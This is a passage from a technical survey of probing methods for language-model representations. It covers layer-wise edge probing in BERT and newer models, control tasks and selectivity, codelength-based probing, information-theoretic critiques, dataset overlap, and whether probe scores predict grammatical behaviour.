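| Depth of the parse tree | syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 2, 5–6 |
| Sequence of top constituents | syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 6–9 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 9–12 |
| Tense of the main verb | semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 5–12 |
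| Number of the subject | semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 6–10 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 4–9 |
| Replaced noun or verb | semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 11–12 |
| Swapped clauses | semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 9–10 |

The two surface tasks do stand apart by layer, but the other eight don't divide into syntax and meaning, as Niu and colleagues point out. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peak between layers 6 and 9. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares two orderings pair by pair and is 1 if they agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. When they ordered the tasks by best layer and compared that with the order surface, syntactic, semantic, τ was 0.596. Without the surface tasks, it fell to 0.269. When they also gave each task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy, τ for the syntactic and semantic tasks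 fell to 0.049.

The labels partly explain this result. Tense and number are labeled semantic but are arguably matters of grammar, as Niu and colleagues concede, so it isn't surprising that they don't separate from syntax. Performance does peak at the very top of the network for the task that most clearly depends on meaning, detecting a randomly replaced noun or verb. The results don't rule out a general rule, but one task isn't enough to support it.

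Jawahar and colleagues' most direct evidence about spans came from clustering. They built a vector for each of 3,000 phrases and 500 other spans from its first and last tokens, and an algorithm sorted the vectors into ten groups without any labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between the groups and the actual phrase types was 0.38 at layer 1 and 0.19 at layer 12. Phrase type therefore affects the vectors most in the lowest layers, which fits the early position of constituents in edge probing. A trained probe may still be able to extract phrase type in higher layers, where other differences between the spans are more prominent.

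### Letting the probe choose the words

Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc that weights both tokens and layers. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the sentence and assigns each token a weight, and the weighted average of the tokens becomes that layer's vector. A second set of weights combines the layer vectors, and a classifier predicts the label from the combined vector. GridLoc computes new layer weights for each sentence, whereas the mixing used for edge probing applies one set to the whole dataset.

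They ran it on the ten sentence-level tasks with the smaller BERT, repeating the training from 20 random starting points and recording 30 stages of each run. The preferred layers again differed between surface tasks and the rest (τ = 0.503 for all ten tasks) but hardly differed between syntactic and semantic tasks (τ = 0.134).

The preferred layer also varied from sentence to sentence and from run to run. For swapped words, its standard deviation across sentences was 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in another. It varied most for tense, with a standard deviation of 2.36 layers. This is expected, because Jawahar and colleagues found that layers 5 to 12 were almost equally good for tense. When eight layers work almost equally well, a probe may favor any of them, so the layer it favors is weak evidence of where BERT keeps the information.

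GridLoc was much more consistent in which words it selected than in which layers. For tense, it focused on the verb, or on the piece of it that carries the ending, such as "-ed". For subject number it focused on the subject noun, and for swapped clauses on the conjunction. It usually selected the same token at every layer. This supports the reasoning behind span-level probes, since a probe with access to the whole sentence mostly selected the word a linguist would have marked. The results also suggest that a property's position in the sentence is easier to establish than its layer.

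Tree depth was the exception, because the probe used different words at different layers. It gave the most weight to prepositions around layer 3, verbs around layer 5 and nouns around layer 7. Niu and colleagues read this as evidence that different parts of speech occupy different layers, even though they all belong to the same stage of the supposed pipeline. The weights of one probe are weak evidence for this, particularly since the probe's recurrent network itself processes the sentence and can combine clues that BERT never combined. Tree depth is also the task on which probes score lowest, at 41% accuracy, so it is unclear how useful those words were.

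### Newer and larger models

BERT is small and old by current standards, and until recently few researchers had repeated the full set of tasks on later models. In *Echoes of BERT*, the October 2025 version of *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani applied eight tasks and both measures to 25 models, including Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, and found the same order. Early layers handled parts of speech and dependencies, middle layers entities and semantic roles, and later layers coreference and relations. The version published at a conference in July 2026, again titled *Model Internal Sleuthing*, covers only a word's base form and inflection, so the pipeline result comes from the October version.

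That result makes it unlikely that the order is specific to BERT or to bidirectional models, but it does less to answer the objections. Both measures are still averages over layers, so a late task might again be one whose score improves slowly from the first layer. Distance between words could also produce the same order in any transformer.

The centre of gravity is also harder to interpret in newer models than in BERT, because vector lengths can differ greatly between layers. The mixing formula multiplies each layer's vectors by the layer's weight, so a layer whose vectors are ten times as long as another's needs only a tenth of the weight to contribute as much. BERT rescales its vectors at the end of every layer, which keeps their lengths similar, but in many newer models the vectors can grow from layer to layer. Li and Subramani found individual values of around 8,000 in the middle layers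 of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with 30 to 40 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Unless researchers rescale the vectors before mixing them, a low weight on a layer with long vectors doesn't show that the layer is unimportant.

A single average can also be misleading when a structure peaks twice. *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments on relations between pairs of items and on analogies, which are more abstract than the relations in edge probing. In the 80-layer Llama 3.3, the representation of both peaked in layers 12 to 16, weakened, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. An 80-layer Qwen model showed the same pattern. With equal peaks at layers 14 and 29, the average would be 21.5, in the dip between them. A plot of the score at every layer would avoid this problem and also show whether a late task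 starts late or improves slowly.

The 2026 version of *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports layer-by-layer results that look little like stages. A linear probe predicted a word's inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at every depth of the English models. Its accuracy on the base form started between 80% and 100% and declined with depth, most of all in BERT-like models. The decline was even steeper in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. Li and Subramani's comparison with random labels suggests that much of the probe's success on base forms in early layers may come from memorizing words, but it gives no such reason to doubt the inflection results.

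## Separating what the probe learns from what the encoder holds

Probing untrained encoders shows how much of a score can come from what the probe learns from the labels. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained recurrent networks with a network of the same design with random weights. The probes predicted parts of speech and supertags, which are 1,327 fine-grained categories that specify how a word combines with the words around it.

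The table gives accuracy in percent for the better of each network's two recurrent layers. The trained network is a bidirectional language model. The baseline assigns each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

| Probe's training data | Tags: baseline | Tags: untrained | Tags: trained | Supertags: baseline | Supertags: untrained | Supertags: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
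| all | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, an untrained network comes within about 3 points of the trained one on part-of-speech tagging and 8 points on supertagging. With 1% of the data, about 400 sentences, the untrained network falls below the baseline.

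Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that even random vectors contain traces of the neighbouring words, and a probe with enough examples can memorize which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its vector, and the probes did better with the untrained network's vectors than with those of any trained network. The trained networks therefore gave the probe less information about the exact neighbours but still led to better tagging, which is good evidence that the networks had learned something about grammar.

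The untrained network also did better at its first layer than at its second, 93.7 against 90.5 on parts of speech. Most of the trained networks showed the same pattern, so a finding that parts of speech are encoded in a low layer may partly reflect the architecture.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's own contribution by giving it labels that no encoder could have learned. Their control task for parts of speech assigns each word type a random tag, drawn so that each tag is about as common as in the real data. For example, "soup" might be tagged as a past-tense verb wherever it occurs. The probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. It has to guess the tags of words that never occur in the training data, which limits the accuracy it can reach.

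The control task for dependencies randomly assigns each word type one of three rules for its head: always the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. The real task is to pick each word's head from all the words in the sentence.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for ELMo's first recurrent layer. A bilinear probe scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors with one learned matrix. The hidden layers have 1,000 units each.

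| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency heads | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency heads | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency heads | two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

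For parts of speech, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises the score on the real task by 0.1 points and on the control task by over 20, so a linear probe is the obvious choice. The choice is less clear for dependencies, where hidden layers raise the real score by three to five points. Some of that gain may come from information that ELMo holds in a form a bilinear probe can't extract.

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to make the larger probes more selective. The most popular method, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, and it mostly failed. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. Selectivity on part-of-speech tagging rose from 4.5 to 16.6, and accuracy was still 97.2.

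Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. With a hidden-layer probe, ELMo's second layer and an untrained recurrent layer scored almost the same on parts of speech, 97.0 and 97.1, but their selectivities were 8.8 and 1.6. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained layer relied on recognizing words, while the probe on ELMo's second layer had to use something else.

Higher selectivity doesn't mean that a layer represents tags better. Between ELMo's first and second layers, the linear probe's selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4, while its accuracy on real tags fell by 0.6 points. Selectivity rose only because accuracy on the control task fell by six points, as words are harder to recognize from the second layer.

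In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to the control task itself. Real words can be ambiguous, but the control task gives each word one tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorizing, since knowing a language involves memorizing many words. Speakers and encoders do need to memorize words, but this is a weaker defence of the probe, because the researcher wants to exclude what the probe itself memorizes.

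The two groups also disagree about one error. Hewitt and Liang's hidden-layer probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe combined two cues, a plural ending and a name, in a way that ELMo had not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe was slightly more accurate overall, so the way to fix such errors is to use an even better probe.

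Control tasks remain in use. Feng and colleagues ran them on BERT and on a Llama model before and after its conversion to two-way attention, and control accuracy was well below real accuracy on all five of their tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies them to 16 parts of speech and 30 dependency relations. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how models count characters, rejects control tasks because they suit only tasks in which the word itself reveals much of the answer. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) uses a different control for syntax probes, which is to predict the distance between the context-free vectors of two words with the same part of speech. This controls for the general quality of the encoder's vectors, which random labels don't measure.

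### A probe that fails one test and passes another

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where control tasks and random encoders lead to opposite conclusions. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by a copy of the span, and had it predict a symbol representing the label. Training left GPT-2's weights fixed and adjusted only a prefix of artificial tokens before the sentence, 200 for tasks with one span and 20 for tasks with two. The table compares this prompt probe with two ordinary probes on parts of speech. Always guessing the most common tag would score 12.6.

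| Probe | Trained GPT-2: real | Trained GPT-2: control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: real | Random GPT-2: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Hidden layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prompt probe barely beats guessing on a GPT-2 with random weights, which suggests that it can learn almost nothing by itself. Li and colleagues trust this result over the probe's selectivity, which is the lowest of the three and suggests that the probe does most of the learning. They point out that all three probes do much worse on the control task when GPT-2's weights are random, so control accuracy depends on the encoder as well as on the probe.

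They are right about control accuracy, but the random GPT-2 result doesn't rule out that the prompt probe learns part of the task itself. A prefix works by steering the model's computations, and a random model has no useful computations to steer. The 74.48% control accuracy shows that a prefix attached to a trained model can memorize thousands of arbitrary labels, so it could presumably learn part of a real task too.

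The prompt probe's higher scores on real tasks need similarly careful interpretation. On entities, it scored 93.8, compared with 88.4 for the hidden-layer probe. The prompt repeats the span after the whole sentence, while the ordinary probes use vectors from the span's original position, before GPT-2 has processed the words that follow.

### Measuring effort as codelength

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes the cost of the probe. Suppose a sender has the vectors and their labels, a receiver has only the vectors, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, the cost is

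L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label yᵢ for the vector xᵢ. A label with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 6.6. This sum is the ordinary training loss of a classifier.

The receiver doesn't have the probe at the start, so the sender has to send that too. A probe that has memorized thousands of arbitrary facts takes more bits to send than one that has found a simple rule. Voita and Titov calculate the total number of bits in two ways.

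The **variational code** charges for the probe directly. Training produces a range of acceptable values for each weight instead of a single value. Write α for the distribution of weights that the two parties agree on in advance, and β for the distribution after training. The codelength is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where E is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term measures how far training has moved the weights from the agreed starting point. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions costs little, because the sender doesn't need to specify it precisely. The method also removes units that aren't worth their cost.

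The **online code** never transmits the probe. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at full price. Both parties then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end. With K possible labels and blocks ending at items t₁, t₂, …, t_S,

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors),

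where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ items. For the 950,028 part-of-speech tags in their training data, the first block is 0.1% of the items, or 950 tags. With 45 possible tags, each costs log₂ 45 = 5.49 bits. Later blocks roughly double the amount sent each time, and a probe trained on half the data encodes the final half. If a probe learns quickly, most of the labels are cheap.

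### Real tags and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using the probe with two hidden layers. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for control tags. Codelengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
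| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, codelength separates the real tags from the control tags much more clearly than accuracy does. Accuracy is 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the control tags, while the codelengths are 85 and 470 kilobits, a factor of 5.5 apart. The real tags take about 0.09 bits each, roughly a sixtieth of their uncompressed length, and the control tags about 0.5. The control tags also need a larger probe. Both probes started with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers, and after training the variational method had kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the control tags.

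At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the control tags than on the real ones. A control tag depends only on the word, which context-free vectors identify very well, while some real tags also depend on context. The codelength is still much shorter for the real tags, because similar words tend to share a tag and the probe doesn't have to memorize each word's tag separately.

Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at layer 0. Accuracy was higher on the control tags for eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code for all ten. On the real tags, changing the random seed changed whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy (97.48 and 97.31 with one seed, 97.38 and 97.48 with another), but layer 1 always had the shorter code.

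### Edge probing with untrained layers

Voita and Titov then ran seven edge-probing tasks on ELMo and on the randomized version that Tenney and colleagues had used, which keeps the trained word vectors. Each cell in the table gives the results for the word vectors alone, the random first layer, and the trained first layer, in that order.

| Task | Accuracy | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
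|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3 / 95.7 / 97.8 | 483 / 273 / 209 | 462 / 294 / 192 |
| Constituents | 75.9 / 77.6 / 86.4 | 1181 / 877 / 603 | 1149 / 1081 / 570 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 / 90.3 / 94.0 | 158 / 103 / 80 | 175 / 106 / 74 |
| Entities | 92.3 / 93.5 / 95.0 | 40 / 34 / 27 | 40 / 35 / 27 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 / 84.4 / 91.9 | 411 / 306 / 228 | 381 / 365 / 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9 / 90.7 / 92.9 | 57.4 / 54.5 / 50.3 | 60 / 65 / 51 |
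| Relations | 55.8 / 69.1 / 75.2 | 11.5 / 9.7 / 8.0 | 15.9 / 11.8 / 8.8 |

The trained layer has the shortest code on every task, so training clearly makes all these labels easier to extract. Voita and Titov also say that context from the random layer helps less than half as much as context from the trained one, which overstates the trained layer's advantage on some tasks. On parts of speech, the random layer provides 77% of the trained layer's saving over the word vectors with the variational code and 62% with the online code. Measured by accuracy, the share is 68%. On dependencies, the share is about 70% on all three measures. The random layer's share on these two tasks is therefore about the same whether measured by codelength or accuracy.

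The two codes also give different results on other tasks. The random layer provides 53% of the saving on constituents with the variational code but only 12% with the online code, and 57% and 9% on semantic roles. This may be because a random layer mixes in context in a form that the probe needs many examples to decode, which the online code penalizes more heavily. Codelength separates real labels from random ones very well, but it separates trained from untrained encoders less sharply, and by an amount that depends on the code. Researchers who use it to compare trained and untrained encoders should report results from both codes.

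### The sentence already contains the labels

Pimentel and colleagues question the distinction between learning a task and extracting information. They define what a probe should measure as mutual information, the amount by which knowing a vector R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty in bits before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss on new data is an estimate that is never too low, apart from sampling error. Therefore

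I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss.

A probe with a lower loss gives a closer estimate of what the encoder holds. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its size, and deliberately weakening it only makes the estimate worse.

Their next step undermines the whole enterprise. Processing can't add information about a label, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If S is the sentence, BERT's vectors for it can't contain more information about T than S does. They also can't contain less, provided that no two sentences have exactly the same vectors, because the sentence could then in principle be reconstructed from them:

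I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. The string "The waiter spilled the soup because he slipped" contains exactly as much information about its own parse as BERT's vectors do. An untrained network's vectors contain the same amount, as long as they are different for every sentence. A perfect probe would therefore score all three the same, and the score would measure how predictable the labels are from English text.

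(The argument covers each of BERT's vectors separately, because each depends on the whole sentence, but not each vector of a left-to-right model.)

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT must be interesting because of how easily a label can be extracted from its vectors. They say the field needs a rigorous definition of ease, but they don't offer one.

Their experiments show the same difficulty. They probed multilingual BERT in 11 languages, choosing the best of 50 probes for each task, and compared it with fastText, a set of context-free word vectors trained separately for each language. The table gives the remaining uncertainty about each label, in bits, for four of the languages.

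| Language | Tags: fastText | Tags: BERT | Dependency labels: fastText | Dependency labels: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.39 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Korean | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Basque | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Turkish | 0.23 | 0.36 | 1.17 | 1.12 |

BERT left less uncertainty than fastText about parts of speech in only five of the 11 languages. It left less about dependency labels in all 11, though Pimentel and colleagues put the gain at 12% at most. That percentage is a share of the total uncertainty, which is 4.48 bits for English dependency labels, and any word vectors easily remove most of that uncertainty. BERT removes 55% of the uncertainty that fastText leaves about English dependency labels.

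For Basque and Turkish tags, BERT's vectors appeared less informative than fastText's. In theory this is impossible, because a contextual vector identifies its word and so can't be less informative than a context-free vector for the same word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) gives the error in the estimate as the difference between how badly the probe fits in the two conditions, which is small only if the two fits are about equally good. With limited training data, the probes evidently fitted fastText's vectors better than BERT's, so even the best of 50 probes was measuring how easily the tags could be extracted.

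### Usable information and conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the proof but not the conclusion that probing is pointless. They compare a document with an encrypted copy, which contains the same information about the document's topic but is useless to a reader without the key. In their view, an encoder does something like decryption, and a probe should measure how much of it the encoder has done.

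They use a quantity called V-information, where V is the set of probes that the researcher allows, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any probe in the set can achieve:

H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(R)[Y],

where f(R)[Y] is the probability that probe f gives to the correct label Y. (Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since no single probe may reach the minimum.) Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

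I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

If V contains every possible function, this measure is ordinary mutual information, and the objection of Pimentel and colleagues applies in full. If V is restricted, processing can create usable information, and the restriction on the probe is part of the claim. A high score for a linear probe means the labels are linearly extractable, and there is no further question of whether the encoder "really" contains them. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which V is right, and a result for one set of probes needn't hold for another.

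V-information also ignores how many examples the probe needs, which codelength takes into account. Hewitt and colleagues regard the two as complementary.

Their paper is mainly about a different flaw in the usual comparison with a lexical baseline. Suppose word vectors alone give the right tag for 90 words out of 100, and contextual vectors encode the tags of only the other ten. A probe on the contextual vectors would score far below 90, so subtracting the baseline would give a negative result, even though the contextual vectors hold exactly the information the word vectors lack.

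Conditional probing gives the baseline vector B to both probes:

score of [B; contextual vector] − score of [B; 0].

The zeros only fill the space left by the contextual vector. In the example, the first probe gets all 100 words right and the second gets 90, so the contextual vector is credited with the difference of ten words.

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo and RoBERTa with linear probes. With ordinary subtraction, ELMo's first layer held 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond what the word vectors provided, and its second layer held 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so the gap between the layers shrank by about half. In RoBERTa, the apparent loss of part-of-speech information in the later layers was limited to information already available from the word vectors. Information from context lasted much deeper into the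 network.

In layer-by-layer studies, a drop in part-of-speech accuracy in late layers may therefore mean only that the word itself has become harder to recognize. The correction had less effect on other tasks: it narrowed the differences between layers for dependency labels and left the curves for entities and sentiment unchanged.

### Test items that repeat the training data

Flaws in the datasets account for some of what a probe learns independently of the encoder. Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 edge-probing datasets and found that many test items repeat training items. If "Google" is always an organization in the training data, a probe can label it correctly in the test data without useful information from the encoder. They estimate that looking up exact matches in the training data could solve 98% of the part-of-speech items in OntoNotes, 71% of its entities, 45% of its constituents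 and 32% of its semantic roles, but only 3% of the items in the relations dataset.

The part-of-speech figures probably overestimate what a lookup table would achieve. Ray Choudhury and Kalra report 97% for the Penn Treebank, but guessing each word's most frequent tag scored only 89.9 on that corpus in Zhang and Bowman's experiments. The higher number would make sense if it counted every test item whose word and tag occur together somewhere in the training data, even when the word also occurs there with other tags.

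Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed these items and compared BERT with a copy with random weights. The table shows accuracy for linear probes. The scores before removal are calculated from the percentage drops they report.

| Task | Items removed | Before: BERT / random | After: BERT / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (OntoNotes) | 98% | 96.5 / 62.0 | 81.6 / 17.4 |
| Entities (OntoNotes) | 71% | 92.9 / 50.7 | 88.0 / 35.8 |
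| Constituents (OntoNotes) | 45% | 71.7 / 46.2 | 62.2 / 38.2 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 32% | 73.3 / 51.0 | 67.8 / 44.5 |
| Dependency labels (English Web Treebank) | 38% | 76.0 / 46.2 | 69.4 / 32.6 |
| Dependency arcs (English Web Treebank) | 42% | 69.7 / 66.4 | 66.5 / 62.7 |

On parts of speech, the gap nearly doubles to 64 points, but the remaining 2% of items, about 4,100, are an unusual sample. If the word and tag in each item never occur together in the training data, any strategy based on recognizing words will fail on them. BERT's 81.6 on such items is impressive, but the random twin's 17.4 mostly reflects how Ray Choudhury and Kalra chose them.

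On semantic roles, the gap between trained and random encoders was 22 points before repeated items were removed and 23 after. Repetition therefore can't be the main reason random encoders sometimes seem to do about as well as trained ones. A likelier reason is the type of random encoder. Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomized all of BERT, including its word vectors, while Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above. The second type is a much stronger baseline, and comparing a trained encoder with it isolates what the trained encoder learned about context.

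Dependency arcs, where the probe decides whether two words are linked, are the exception. BERT beats its random twin by only four points on the English Web Treebank and about one point on the Penn Treebank. The probe's design probably explains much of this. Ray Choudhury and Kalra give it the average of the two words' vectors, and a linear probe on an average can only add up a contribution from each word. It can learn that verbs are often heads, but not that "soup" goes with "spilled" rather than "slipped". With a hidden layer, BERT's lead grows to about seven points on both treebanks. Liu and colleagues' linear probe on a middle layer of the smaller BERT scored 86.5 on the same kind of task.

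### Whether codelength is still needed

Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that codelength is unnecessary for these tasks if ordinary probes separate trained from random encoders on clean data. The comparison doesn't support this very well, since their ordinary probes already separated the two on most tasks before they cleaned the data. Their results also don't show how accuracy would perform against Voita and Titov's harder baseline on clean data.

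They have a theoretical argument too. For a simple probe with p parameters and n training items, the cost of communicating the probe is approximately

K* ≈ (p/2) log n.

The formula has no term for the encoder. If it holds, describing the probe takes the same number of bits for trained and random vectors, so any difference in codelength comes from how well the probe fits the labels, which an ordinary probe already measures.

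A rough calculation suggests that the formula doesn't hold here. A linear probe that predicts 48 tags from 768 numbers has 36,912 parameters. With 2.07 million training items, the formula gives a codelength of about 387 kilobits for the probe alone. Voita and Titov used a larger probe, yet their total codelength for that dataset, including the labels, was 209 kilobits with the trained ELMo layer. The formula ignores a term that doesn't grow with the dataset, and that term is evidently not negligible for probes of this size. The pruned probes support the same conclusion. Two networks that started out identical ended up with very different sizes because their labels differed in regularity.

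Their claim is narrower than the headline suggests, since they restrict it to large datasets and say that it isn't a general criticism of codelength. Within those limits, their advice to remove repeated items is sound. Removing them is easy, and a score on new items alone is easier to interpret than one that also includes familiar items. Codelength is still useful when two encoders score the same, because it measures the effort needed to reach a given score.

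### Grammar or just the neighbouring words

Removing repeated spans doesn't stop a probe from exploiting the words around them. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) measured how well a probe can identify those words from a single vector. The probe had 64 hidden units and chose from a vocabulary of 8,282 words. The table gives, in percent, its best accuracy across the smaller BERT's layers and its accuracy at ELMo's first recurrent layer.

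| Word to identify | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| the word itself | 84.8 | 81.5 |
| the next word | 62.3 | 43.7 |
| the previous word | 51.2 | 43.9 |
| two positions away | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| three positions away | 14.7 | 12.8 |

BERT's vector for "the" in "the soup" would often be enough to identify "soup". Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis is that a probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words and learns the grammar from its training labels. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual baselines aren't enough to reject it. Control tasks and context-free vectors contain no information about neighbours. Random encoders contain some, but a trained encoder might outperform them simply because it stores the neighbours in a more convenient form.

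Limiting the probe's training data didn't separate what the probe learns from what the encoder holds either. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that with up to 1,024 training examples for dependency labels, or 512 for arcs, probes were more accurate on context-free vectors than on BERT's sixth layer. If BERT's middle layers represented dependencies explicitly, a probe should need few examples to find them there. The probe seemed to learn easy cases first, such as the link between "the" and its noun, and "the" is easiest to recognize from a context-free vector.

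The length of the vectors mattered too. ELMo's word vectors have 512 numbers and its recurrent layers have 1,024. When Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled the length of the word vectors by repeating them, which adds no information, the probe learned faster and, with up to 2,048 training examples, did better on them than on the first recurrent layer. The online code is shorter when a probe learns faster, so part of a difference in codelength between encoders may come from the length of their vectors.

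These results also fit the idea that the order of tasks across layers comes from the distance between the relevant words. BERT's vectors are most informative about immediate neighbours in layers 2 and 3, and about words two positions away in layer 6.

Zhang and Bowman's experiment is the best evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. Their untrained networks held more information about the identity of neighbouring words than the trained ones, yet probes tagged words less accurately from the untrained representations. This shouldn't happen if probes use only identity. Kunz and Kuhlmann could answer that a trained encoder stores approximate information about each neighbour, so that a probe can detect that the next word resembles "soup" without identifying it. But an encoder that groups words by how they behave in sentences has already learned something grammatical. Zhang and Bowman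 used recurrent networks, and repeating their comparison with BERT and an untrained model of the same architecture would show whether the result also holds for transformers.

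## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A label can be readable from a vector and still have no effect on the model's output. Suppose a probe recovers the number of the subject in "The waiters who spilled the soup" from the vector for "soup". Researchers might then make any of three claims, each stronger than the last:

- The vector contains enough information for a probe to tell that the subject is plural.
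- The model's prediction of the next word depends on that information, so removing it makes the prediction worse.
- The information does what grammar says it should, so changing it from plural to singular makes "was" more likely and "were" less likely.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, because later layers may ignore the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) cite an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require. The second claim doesn't imply the third either, because damaging a vector can make predictions worse in ways unrelated to agreement. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar spectrum of evidence, from tests of behaviour through edge probing to interventions on the model's internals.

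### Probe scores and grammar tests

If models rely on the syntax that probes recover, models with higher probe scores might be expected to make fewer grammatical mistakes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical behaviour with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a single grammatical contrast:

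- The guests who conceal every waiter donate.
- The guests who conceal every waiter donates.

A model passes if it gives the first sentence a higher probability than the second. The pairs come from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 13 phenomena.

The probe score was the attachment score, the share of links in a dependency tree that a probe recovers. The three probes were Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a more constrained variant of it, and a probe that identified each word's head, for which the direction of a link also counted.

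None of the three scores significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. For the structural probe, a 10-point higher attachment score was associated with a 1.3-point higher BLiMP score (p = 0.12). The variant gave almost the same result, and the head probe showed no relationship (p = 0.998).

Anaphor agreement (whether "herself" matches "the waitress", for example) was the only individual phenomenon that had a significant relationship with a syntactic probe. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this relationship is spurious. Their control probe, which involves no syntax, significantly predicted accuracy on a different phenomenon, irregular word forms. A non-syntactic probe can therefore produce a similar fit, but that doesn't explain the anaphor result, which stayed significant when they added the control to the analysis. A better reason for caution is that nearly all the models scored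 above 93% on anaphor agreement, which leaves little variation to explain.

They also checked single links. In the guests example, the model must connect "donate" to "guests" and not to "waiter". On three of four difficult sets of pairs, the probe's success at finding the crucial link matched the model's success on the pair in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models, which is about what chance would produce. If a probe found the link in 60% of sentences and a model passed 70% of the pairs, the two results would match 54% of the time even if they were unrelated.

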